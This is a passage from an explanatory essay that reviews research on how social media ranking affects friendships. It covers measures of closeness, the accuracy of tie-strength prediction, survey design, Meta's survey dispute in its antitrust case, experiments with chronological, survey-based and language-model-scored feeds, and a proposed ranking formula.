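| The student does not | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off using TikTok whether or not classmates use it, by $55 in one case and $39 in the other. Yet if everyone uses it, everyone is $24 worse off than if nobody did. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the person who abstains while everyone else uses TikTok is the worst off. When the researchers asked students why they used an app they wished did not exist, the most common answer was "fear of missing out".

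The figures in the second table depend on the assumption that the smaller network and the deactivated campus are comparable. The answers are also open to doubt, because students may have taken the question about switching off a whole campus as a request for their opinion of TikTok, and someone who disapproves of the app might pay a little to say so. But the researchers gave students a financial incentive to answer truthfully, and $24 is a lot for a student to spend just to express disapproval.

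Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates hold other people's behavior fixed. Their $94 is therefore the price of leaving Facebook while others stay, which is compatible with the trap. Such a price can be high because an app brings friends together or because it makes people who stay away worse off, and the surplus calculation counts both as the same benefit.

This weakens the claim that if people keep coming back to a platform, they must be better off with it. It weakens the evidence from Instagram's Reels holdout less, because people with and without Reels had about the same amount to lose by leaving their friends behind.

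The trap does not depend mainly on ranking. A student who fears missing a joke that everybody will repeat at lunch would fear it with a chronological feed too. Ranking might make the problem worse by showing the same few videos to everyone on a campus, or ease it by showing each student different ones. The experiment was not designed to test these effects, because it switched off whole accounts.

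### Notifications in batches

Limiting notifications is a milder change, because people keep the app and everything in it. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested this with 237 people in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*. Some received phone notifications as usual, some in batches at predictable times, and some not at all.

People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and in a better mood than those who got them as usual. They also felt less stressed and more in control of their phones. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits, and they were more anxious and more afraid of missing out.

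Comparing batched notifications with none separates the effect of interruption from the effect of information. A person who gets three batches a day still learns that a friend has written, a few hours late at most, while a person who gets none has to keep checking. On this evidence, the interruptions are harmful but the news is worth having, which would also help explain why people in Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications ended up using the platform more.

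The delay caused by batching can also matter for a friendship. Most messages can wait until the evening, but a friend who writes from a hospital waiting room may need an answer within minutes, and batching delays her message along with a shop's sale announcement. A trial could avoid this by immediately delivering messages from a few people the participant chooses, and could then ask those people whether they found the participant easier or harder to reach.

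## The difficulty of measuring the value of a relationship

The experiments described so far measured mood, time and job moves, but none followed particular friendships to see whether they got better or worse. A platform that wanted its ranking to benefit users' friendships would need a way to measure that benefit, and so would anyone checking whether it had succeeded. Researchers have several measures, but each leaves out something important.

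### Choosing what to ask

The Inclusion of the Other in the Self scale, from 1992, measures closeness with pictures. It shows people seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping, and asks which pair best describes their relationship with a particular person. *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2015) reports studies of the scale with 772 people in the United States. The scale takes less than a minute, yet the answers correlated at 0.85 with an index that combined several scales, one of which has 69 questions. On average, people rated the closest person in their lives 5.2, a friend 3.7 and an acquaintance 2.3. *Introducing IOS11 as an extended interactive version* (Baader, Starmer and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an 11-point version, which can record smaller differences.

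Time together is easier for a platform to record than closeness, but it is a poor substitute. When people rated their closest relationship, the overlapping-circles measure of closeness had a correlation of 0.31 with the time the pair had spent alone together in the past week. The correlation rose to 0.49 in a sample that also included friends and acquaintances, so time together distinguishes a spouse from an acquaintance better than it ranks the people who matter most.

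A close relationship can be a bad one. The 69-question scale counts a person's influence over someone's spending and social life as a sign of closeness, so a relationship with a controlling boyfriend would score high on those questions.

Other measures ask about different things. Here are the answers that an invented man might give after moving to a new city:

| Measure | What it asks | His answer |
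|---|---|---|
| Closeness scale | How close he is to one person | Very close to his sister, who lives far away |
| Loneliness scale | How often he lacks company | Most evenings |
| Perceived support | Whether people would help if he needed it | Yes, his sister would |
| Received support | What help he has had lately | None this month |

A feed that showed a user more of his sister's news might bring them closer but leave his evenings as lonely as before. One that led him to a local running club might make him less lonely without changing how close he is to his sister. Which feed counts as a success depends on whether the platform measures his loneliness or his closeness to his sister.

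None of these measures records what kind of relationship two people have. In *Coloring in the Links*, Deri, Rappaz and colleagues (2018) reviewed 19 influential works on relationships, then had 200 online workers supply and rate words that describe relationships. They arrived at ten dimensions: similarity, trust, romance, social support, identity, respect, knowledge exchange, power, fun and conflict.

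Suppose a woman's boss and her oldest friend both have a tie strength of 0.6 because she is in touch with them equally often. If she posts that she has been having panic attacks, a system that has only these scores can't distinguish the boss from the friend. Her tie with the friend is mostly trust and support, while her tie with the boss is mostly power, and she may not want the boss to see the post at all. Deri and colleagues suggest that a feed could show posts about distress first to friends who can give emotional support.

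Deri and colleagues tested the dimensions on data from about 80,000 users of aNobii, a social network for book lovers, by predicting whether one user had written to another. Given one pair with such a message and one without, a standard method that counts shared contacts identified the pair with the message 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sorting the shared contacts by type, using the words in their messages, raised the figure to 80.3 percent, and combining both methods raised it to 84.1 percent.

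A plain count of mutual contacts therefore discards useful information. But the test predicted whether people exchanged messages, which is a form of engagement, and did not measure whether the relationships did them any good. Deri and colleagues call their word matching crude, and it left out three dimensions for which the workers had supplied no words. One of these was knowledge exchange, the main thing Granovetter's weak ties provide.

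The best remedy is to choose measures that suit the purpose and report them separately. A test of whether a feed keeps old friends in touch could use the circles to measure closeness to several named friends and add a question about loneliness. If closeness rose while loneliness stayed the same, averaging them would hide both results.

### Finding close friends among hundreds

Platforms can survey only some of their users, so they have to predict closeness for the rest. The accuracy of such predictions is easy to misread, because most people on a friend list are not close friends. Suppose a user has 400 friends, 20 of whom are close, and a model is right 85 percent of the time about both kinds:

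| | Flagged as close | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 close friends | 17 | 3 |
| 380 others | 57 | 323 |

The model flags 74 people as close, but only 17 of them (23 percent) are. Accuracy alone is misleading here because a model that labeled nobody as close would classify 95 percent of the list correctly.

Published figures need careful interpretation. Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*, asked Facebook users to name their closest friends in real life, then used six months of Facebook activity to try to identify the first friend each person named. Their model was right 84 percent of the time, finding 582 of the 789 closest friends (74 percent) and wrongly flagging 47 of 789 other friends (6 percent) as closest.

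In that sample, 93 percent of the people the model flagged were closest friends, but so were half of the people in the sample. With the same error rates, the model would flag about 15 close friends and 23 others for the user with 400 friends, so only about 39 percent of the people flagged would be close friends. The share may be even lower, because a person's twentieth-closest friend is probably harder to identify than their closest.

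Jones and colleagues did almost as well, at 82 percent, by just adding up a pair's interactions. That is far better than the 61 percent Gilbert and Karahalios estimated for a rule based on ten messages. The difference is probably because telling a best friend from another friend is easier than sorting a whole list of friends into stronger and weaker ties. On average, respondents had commented on their closest friend's posts 38 times in six months, compared with twice for the other friends.

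A platform can raise the share of correct flags by setting a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more close friends. A better remedy is to let the model draw up a list of close friends and the user correct it. Checking 74 names takes a few minutes, but few people would finish checking 400. The user could also add the three close friends the model missed, if the platform made it easy to search for them.

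The harm from these errors depends on how the system acts on them. Moving 57 acquaintances slightly up the feed is a small nuisance, but hiding three close friends is worse, and the user may never notice it.

### Help that nobody has needed yet

Some of those missed friends will be people who are seldom in touch but would help in a crisis. If a friend gives someone serious help once in ten years, a six-month record like the one Jones and colleagues used has a one in 20 chance of covering it. Even then, the platform probably couldn't identify a night on a friend's sofa as help.

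Friends who leave no trace on a platform may also be missing from the research. Of the 1,656 people who began the survey by Jones and colleagues, only 789 gave usable answers. Many of the others had misspelled a friend's name or left part of it out, but some had named a friend who had no Facebook account. The model's 74 percent success rate does not cover friends without accounts.

The simplest remedy is to ask people whom they would turn to for help. Psychologists distinguish perceived support, the belief that one's social network will help when needed, from the help people receive. According to *The structure of the multidimensional scale of perceived social support*, studies have found only a modest correlation between the two.

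A low correlation between perceived and received support could mean that people misjudge their friends. It could also mean that people with reliable friends go through long periods when they need no help, so data on received support would not capture the value of those friendships. *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers* pooled studies of people who look after relatives and found a moderate association. An earlier review had found a stronger one among adults in general, although people who need help all the time might be expected to judge it more accurately.

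Researchers could learn more by following people until some of them face a crisis. If they asked 10,000 people whom they would turn to for help, and 3 percent fell seriously ill or lost someone close within a year, they would have 300 cases in which to check who helped and whether a closeness model had ranked those helpers low. Such a study would still miss part of the value of these friendships, because knowing that a friend would come can comfort even someone who never has to call.

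### When two friends disagree

Most of these measures rely on an account from only one of the two people in a relationship. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) asked 84 students on a management course to score each classmate from 0 (a stranger) through 3 (a friend) to 5 (one of their best friends). The students also predicted the score each classmate would give them.

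When students scored a classmate as a friend, they expected the classmate to do the same 94 percent of the time. Only 53 percent of the friendships were mutual, but this figure counts pairs, so it is not directly comparable with the first. Both students named each other in 413 pairs and only one did in 362, so 826 of 1,188 nominations, or about 70 percent, were returned. The students were still too optimistic, but by less than the difference between 94 and 53 percent.

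In five other datasets that Almaatouq and colleagues examined, between 34 and 53 percent of friendships were mutual. Many of the friendships children report are also one-sided. In *Evolution of social relationships between first-year students at middle school*, students returned 57 to 58 percent of positive ties, compared with the 23 to 25 percent expected by chance. In *Cardiac synchrony, peer relationships, and affective experiences in children during group interactions*, an average of 28 percent of the pairs in a group were mutual friends and 14 percent were one-sided friendships, or about a third of all friendships.

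A cutoff exaggerates some of this disagreement. If one student gives a 3 and the other a 2, the friendship counts as one-sided even though the scores differ by only one point. Within the friendships, the two students' scores had a correlation of 0.36, which is low partly because the calculation leaves out pairs who agreed that they were not friends.

Asking one person to guess the other's view does not solve the problem. The students' predictions correlated at 0.95 with their own scores, so they mostly assumed that their feelings were returned. Similarly, *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* asked participants how satisfied they were with their friendships and how satisfied they thought their friends were. The two answers correlated at 0.80, and the researchers averaged them with a closeness rating into one measure of friendship quality. That measure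 is consistent but still reflects only one friend's view.

The other person's view of a friendship can matter too. Almaatouq and colleagues also analyzed an exercise program in which each participant had "buddies" who could see, and sometimes earned money from, the participant's progress. Participants became more active if they and a buddy considered each other friends, or if only the buddy considered the participant a friend, but there was no clear effect if only the participant did. With 76 participants, the difference between the two one-sided cases could easily be chance, but it suggests that a platform that asks only one person about a friendship might ask the wrong one.

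The remedy is to ask both friends separately. However, a feed that promoted only friends who had named each other would reveal users' answers. A man who had named an old roommate and then saw nothing from him for months could guess that the roommate had not named him. Using paired answers to evaluate a feed is safer than using them to decide what appears in it. One-sided friendships can also be worth keeping, as when a student values a former teacher who barely remembers her.

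### Small effects and missing answers

Even with a good measure, a test needs a lot of answers. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that the test will detect a real effect of a given size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For a comparison of two equal groups, these choices lead to the formula:

answers needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in SD)²

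Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take 2 × 7.84 / 0.05², or about 6,300 answers in each group. That would be a large effect for a change in ranking, since leaving Facebook completely improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD. Detecting 0.02 SD, roughly the size of Burke and Kraut's coefficient for messages and other direct contact, would take about 39,000 answers in each group.

Many people ignore surveys. If 5 percent respond, researchers must invite 126,000 people in each group to get 6,300 answers. Surveying both friends in a pair is harder. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of responding, both will respond in only one pair in 400, so the same test would need about 2.5 million pairs in each group. Meta has enough users for this, but university researchers would have to recruit and pay pairs of friends.

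Surveying people before the test as well as after it multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. Burke and Kraut's closeness ratings had a correlation of 0.91 from one month to the next, which would cut 6,300 answers to about 1,100. Over a longer test the correlation would be lower, and at 0.6 the test would need about 4,000 answers.

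A large sample does not remove the bias that arises if the new feed changes who answers the survey. Suppose contented users rate their friendships 0.5 SD higher than other users do, and they make up 50 percent of respondents in the control group but 60 percent in the treatment group because the new feed led more of them to stay and answer. The treatment group's average will be 0.05 SD higher even if nobody's friendships have changed. The best protection is to follow up with everyone who answered before the test, including those who have stopped using the app.

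### When the survey becomes the target

A question that works well in a test can become less reliable once a platform ranks by the answers. One reason is statistical. Suppose each of 500 posts has a 50 percent chance of getting a "yes" when a user is asked whether it was worth seeing, but a model predicts 60 percent for half of them and 40 percent for the other half. The top of the feed will contain only posts that the model scored too high. A team that trusted the predictions would think it had improved the feed, but users would be no happier with it.

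People also adapt to how they are measured. Some Facebook users already ignore or like their friends' posts to influence what they see, and they could answer surveys with the same aim. Friends who insist that a teenager keep up a Snapchat streak might also press the teenager to list them as close. A team whose bonus depends on the survey score might find that people give warmer answers just after seeing a photo of a baby, and show the survey then.

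A platform can guard against this by using one set of survey questions to train its ranking models and a separate set, kept out of training, to check the results. Meta already asks users about closeness to train Friend Bubbles. It could separately ask a random sample of users whether they had felt supported by a particular friend in the past month. If the ranking scores rose but the answers to the second question did not improve, the scores would probably no longer be a reliable measure. Ideally, an outside organization would run the second survey, since the platform has an interest in the result.

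More detailed questions also intrude further on people's privacy. Deri and colleagues built a website where people log in with a social media account and label their relationships with ten friends using the ten dimensions, which include romance, power and conflict. The site can also collect the text of Twitter replies between the user and these friends. The researchers describe asking the user for consent but do not mention asking the friends.

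Jones and colleagues expected private messages to reveal more about closeness than public posts on a friend's wall. A model that counted only private messages was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one that counted only wall posts. This suggests that a platform could measure closeness almost as well without intruding on private messages, although people wrote on each other's walls much more in 2010 than they do now.

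Researchers can also protect individual answers by adding randomness to them. Before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question about a friend, each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer according to the second toss. Researchers can't be sure what a particular "yes" means, but they can still estimate what share of the group would truthfully answer "yes". However, the method roughly halves any measured difference between two groups, so a test needs about four times as many answers to detect it.

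### The dispute over Meta's surveys

Even if a platform solved these problems, a skeptic could object that survey answers mean very little. The antitrust case against Meta gave this objection considerable support. Meta regularly asks people whether Facebook and Instagram care about their users, whether the apps are good for the world, and how satisfied people are with them. The scores had fallen over the years, and the FTC argued that the decline showed the apps had become worse.

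The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the argument. Meta's head of survey research testified that the survey scores mainly measured the company's reputation, and the evidence largely supported him. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced he would give much of his wealth to charity. They fell when Facebook blocked posts about protests against COVID lockdowns, and again when it left up posts by Donald Trump. They also differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. Judge Boasberg concluded that "any signal is drowned in noise" and compared using the surveys to judging Exxon Mobil's oil by asking people how they feel about the company.

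According to the FTC's post-trial filing, Meta's own analyses linked falling scores to changes in the apps, such as more ads and more content from strangers. One document listed connecting with friends and family among the "top drivers" of sentiment. Boasberg accepted that the surveys detected some reactions to Meta's products. But a survey that also responds to the news is a poor way to tell whether a product has declined over several years.

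His reasoning applies much less to questions about a particular friend or post, because a scandal at Meta gives people no reason to feel differently about their friends. Similarly, asking drivers about Exxon Mobil reveals little about its oil, but asking whether their car started this morning might reveal something.

Even if bad news did affect such answers, comparisons could remove most of the effect. Suppose a user would normally give a friend's post 6 out of 7 and a stranger's video 4, and a scandal lowers all of her ratings by a point. Her average rating falls, but the post is still two points ahead of the video. Random assignment works in a similar way, since both groups read the same news.

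Boasberg also noted that sentiment scores predict behavior poorly. One Meta study found no significant and consistent effect of sentiment on how often people posted, commented or liked posts. Answers about particular friends predict behavior better, as shown by the large difference in comments between closest friends and others. But if these answers matched behavior perfectly, they would add nothing to the behavioral data. They are most useful for people like the 207 closest friends whom Jones and colleagues' model missed.

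One weakness of specific questions is that people may answer them out of loyalty. A man might feel disloyal saying that his brother's tenth post about a marathon wasn't worth seeing, and so say that it was. Asking him to compare the post with a stranger's video would not remove this bias, because he feels no loyalty to the stranger. Gächter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between people's scores on a questionnaire about how well they knew someone and their tendency to give socially desirable answers.

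A platform could check whether users call a brother's posts worthwhile out of loyalty by offering some of them a choice between watching the next video immediately and waiting ten seconds for his next post. If most of those who had called his posts worthwhile chose not to wait, their ratings would deserve less weight.

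## Proposals for ranking by welfare, and tests of them

Most proposals for better feeds either change what the ranking system maximizes or let users decide that. Researchers and platforms have tested many of these proposals, sometimes on thousands of people for months, but have mostly measured time spent, political attitudes and opinions of posts. Only two of the tests below included any question about people's connections with others, and none followed particular friendships.

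### Newest posts first

The simplest proposal is to show the newest posts first, so that a friend's place in the feed doesn't depend on how often people click on her posts. Guess and colleagues tested this in 2020 by giving some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that over the next three months these users spent on average 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. The share of untrustworthy content in their feeds rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. However, Meta's usual ranking also takes quality into account, so this does not mean that ranking by predicted engagement favors trustworthy posts.

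Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological timeline from 2016 onward. They saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

Platforms object to chronological feeds mainly because people use them less, but lower use does not prove harm. A more serious problem for friendships is that a chronological feed also hides friends, based on when they post rather than on predicted clicks. Suppose 200 posts reach someone's feed each day at an even rate, and she reads the newest 20 at nine every evening. She sees only posts made since about 6:36 p.m., so she misses a close friend who always posts at breakfast.

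As Cunningham and colleagues point out, tests like these also measure only the effect on viewers. The tests would miss any readers gained by a friend whose posts are rarely clicked.

### Ranking by what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

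Users liked the tweets the algorithm selected only slightly more than the newest tweets (by 0.06 SD), and they liked the political tweets it selected less (by 0.18 SD). The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD).

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline of the ten tweets that scored highest on the users' answers. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. These tweets were less angry than those the algorithm chose and made readers happier.

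One objection is that people may ask for an echo chamber. The simulated timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A system that learned from such answers might show someone fewer posts from a cousin who votes differently, even posts about her children. Milli and colleagues partly addressed the problem by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one.

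The simulation also had an advantage that no platform has, because it sorted tweets by answers that the same people had just given about them. A platform must predict the answers, and one told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, choosing the better half of a set of posts with perfect knowledge raises the average answer by 0.8 SD, while choosing it with these predictions raises it by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 SD. Platforms can compensate by choosing from more posts. Taking only the top 5 percent by predicted answer would raise the average by about 0.41 SD.

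The Twitter survey asked about tweets and not about users' relationships with the people who wrote them. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, came closer to friendship by auditing how Facebook ranked posts by people's friends. Their theory is that people favor their own racial or religious group more when they choose quickly, so an algorithm that learns from quick choices will be more biased than its users want to be. They model the probability that someone engages with a post as:

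P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u × (1 − b × g)))

Here u is what the post is worth to the viewer, and g is 1 if its author belongs to another group and 0 if not. The bias, b, is larger for quick choices. Suppose a post by a friend of another race is worth 2, and one by a friend of the same race is worth 1.2. If the viewer chooses slowly and b is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.77, and the more valuable post ranks first. If the viewer is scrolling fast and b is 0.5, the first probability drops to 0.73 and the less valuable post ranks first.

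In the audit, American users said how much they wanted to see each of their friends' posts. Facebook tended to give higher ranks to the posts they wanted more. But among posts that users wanted equally, it favored those by friends of the same race. On average, posts by same-race friends in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. Agan and colleagues found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's recommendations of new friends, which are based on more deliberate choices.

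Users may have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of another race. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have made the friend recommendations look biased too. The audit measured interest in friends' posts, not how the friendships fared. Even so, it is good evidence that engagement ranking can hold back posts from friends whom people want to hear from.

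Ranking by closeness might not solve this problem. Friends of different races probably have fewer friends in common, so a closeness model that counts mutual friends could rank them lower too. A platform could check for this by repeating the audit on its own model.

### Training on survey answers

Many platforms already use stated preferences to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with people from seven platforms, five of which said they used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by how it predicted people would answer its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Facebook also tried predicting which posts people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post. When it ranked with these predictions, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent.

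The usual objection is that people will use the platform less. The evidence on this comes mostly from changes that demoted low-quality content, and it suggests that early losses can reverse:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |

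Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, which would have been too short to detect either reversal. Several platforms said at the workshop that predictions from at least one of their surveys were associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Another objection is that a company can choose a survey question to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues write that platforms can experiment with the wording until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A platform could address this objection by publishing its question and its reasons for choosing it before it collects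 answers.

Surveys are harder to game than likes and settings. The platform picks at random whom to ask and about which post, so one determined person has little influence. By contrast, some people report or block posts to make them less visible to everyone else, and platforms have had to limit the effect of those signals.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their wellbeing to evaluate MSI ranking, its most ambitious attempt to rank for relationships. It found no difference in wellbeing between people who had the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone without it for six months. In a holdout test that year, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. Facebook also measured whether the feed showed people who were important to the user, one of the few outcomes in this literature that concern relationships. The effect on this measure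 was at best barely significant.

The wellbeing result is fairly informative because the survey could detect small effects. If each group had 50,000 people, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations. If the holdout had only 5,000, the effect would have to be about 0.04 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, which is still smaller than the effect of leaving Facebook.

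However, spillover could have hidden MSI's main promised benefit, more comments from friends. Most friends of the people in the holdout presumably had MSI, so both groups may have received the extra comments.

Platform staff at the workshop had also found general wellbeing very hard to change. One platform said that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can, for example, reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. Asking whether a particular friend has been in touch is similarly narrow, so a change in ranking is more likely to affect the answer.

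### Feeds that follow instructions

Surveys show a platform which posts people like but not why. A language model can sort posts by their content, using criteria the user chooses.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this with 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, achievement and tradition. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, definitions of the values and two examples they had scored by hand. The model then scored each tweet on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers checked the model's scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

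Users give each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and a tweet's score is the sum of weight × value score. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's essay about nursing her father | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Old friend's news of a promotion | 1 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Sister's photo of her tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

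The user asked for posts that express caring and was shown one from a stranger. The model scores what a post expresses and ignores who wrote it, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This limitation is serious for friendship, because a dull post can matter a great deal when it comes from a close friend.

The researchers tested whether people could recognize their own values in the resulting feeds. In one experiment, 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed and correctly picked the one ranked by a value important to them 76 percent of the time. In the other, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one weight recognized their feed 73 percent of the time, but those who changed more than one did so only 62 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

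For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to Twitter's order (a rank correlation of 0.06). Twitter's order had emphasized pleasure and novelty, and the new feeds gave much more space to concern for other people. That participants could recognize their feed is weak evidence that it helped them. They used it in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept using it or been better off.

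Some people might use such controls to filter out every value they disagree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's setting for any value can depart from what is normal in the population. This would protect variety, but it would also override users' choices and so bring back some of the paternalism that the controls were meant to avoid.

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people describe the feed they want in their own words instead of using sliders. The system, Bonsai, works on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit. Bonsai fetches recent posts from those sources, and the model scores each post from 0 to 10 by how well it fits. Bonsai removes posts that score 0, ranks the rest separately by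 fit, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights that the user chooses. Reviewers checked a sample of the posts and judged 70 percent relevant, but said that 7 percent should not have been included.

Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They built 36 feeds, mostly around topics such as quantum computing or college basketball. Only six included instructions about people the user already knew or followed. One participant noticed that the posts she engaged with most came from accounts she already followed, and went back to Bluesky's ordinary "Following" feed.

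Still, the interviews contain a good argument for not letting likes affect rankings, since people could then go back to liking posts just to be kind. One participant was glad to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying about how it would change the feed. Others said that they had followed colleagues out of politeness and ended up with posts they didn't want. Some of the Facebook users whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, liked friends' posts in order to see more of them.

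Building a feed this way takes effort. Six of the 15 people were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. Some also found it uncomfortable to put their preferences into words. One, who was worried about creating an echo chamber, said, "It just feels bad to explicitly write these rules." Writing a rule to see fewer posts from a brother would probably feel worse than scrolling past them.

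Privacy is also a concern, since a language model has to read everything it ranks. Bluesky posts are mostly public, but a similar system for Facebook would send friends' private posts to whichever company runs the model. The platform could avoid this by running the model itself.

### Six months of altered feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several alternative rankings for much longer. They held a competition, chose three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, so the researchers did not need the platforms' cooperation. The test covered 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

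Two of the rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added posts that challenge political stereotypes, political posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources to the feed. None of the five used closeness between friends.

Across the five rankings, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by 0.027 SD. The estimated change in wellbeing was close to zero (−0.003 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day from an average of about 5.5, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes from an average of about 3. A platform therefore can't assume that every change to its ranking will reduce use.

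The survey also asked whether people had experienced a meaningful connection with others on each platform in the past two weeks. This is the closest any independent test here came to asking about friendship. Stray and colleagues had planned to report it as a separate outcome, but they combined it with three other questions, on learning something useful, having a bad experience and seeing content that was bad for the world. The combined index got worse by 0.038 SD. People may have felt less connected, or they may only have seen more bad news. The researchers already have the answers to the connection question, and reporting them separately would help to settle this.

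The two rankings that only reordered existing posts had no clear effect on the index. Adding news lowered it by 0.068 SD, and adding posts that challenge stereotypes lowered it by 0.064 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that the new posts may have displaced ones that users found meaningful. If so, even worthwhile posts from strangers can displace posts from people the user knows.

The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Because their friends' feeds were also mostly unchanged, the test, like Facebook's MSI survey, could not measure what happens when everyone switches.

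### Friends tabs and other settings

A separate tab for friends' posts, like the one Facebook has added, avoids much of the difficulty of ranking. If a user has only 10 or 20 new posts from friends, the number Tom Alison mentioned at the antitrust trial, their order hardly matters, and neither does the accuracy of a model that estimates how close the friends are. Nobody has to open the tab, so it also avoids the charge of paternalism.

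That is also its weakness. Most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that only a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following. A 2021 Meta document shows how much depends on the default. Only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default.

A good test would therefore make the app open on the friends tab for a random group of users, who could switch back whenever they liked. If most stayed with it for months and said they felt more in touch with their friends, that would be strong evidence for the tab. The platform would have to keep the share of friends' posts in the main feed constant during the test. Otherwise people might use the tab only because the main feed no longer showed their friends' posts.

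Prompting people to review their choices may work better than waiting for them to find a setting. Braghieri (2026) gave some Facebook users an easy way to reconsider which news pages they followed. These users made large changes that brought their choices closer to their stated preferences, even without new information about the pages. Information alone had no effect. The experiment was about news, but a platform could do the same with friends by occasionally listing friends whose posts a user has not seen for a while and asking which ones the user misses.

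### A formula for keeping in touch

Most of these proposals consider only the reader. LinkedIn has described a ranking that also counts what a reply is worth to the person who wrote the post. An objective aimed at friendships could combine this with two ideas from notifications, which are to measure the difference that a message makes and to penalize repetition. One way to write it is:

score = E + λ × (V + U × B) / (1 + n)

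- E is the existing engagement score.
- V is the probability that the viewer would say the post was worth seeing.
- U is how much seeing the post raises the probability that the viewer contacts the friend within a week.
- B is what that contact is worth to the friend, on a scale where 1 is the value to a viewer of a post worth seeing.
- n is the number of the friend's posts that the viewer has already seen this week.
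- λ is the weight that the platform gives to friendship.

For posts by strangers, only E counts. Here are four invented posts competing for the top of a woman's feed, with λ set to 1:

| Post | E | V | U | B | n | Friendship term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband's lunch | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Old school friend's new baby | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
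| Acquaintance's provocative joke | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Stranger's video | 0.90 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0.90 |

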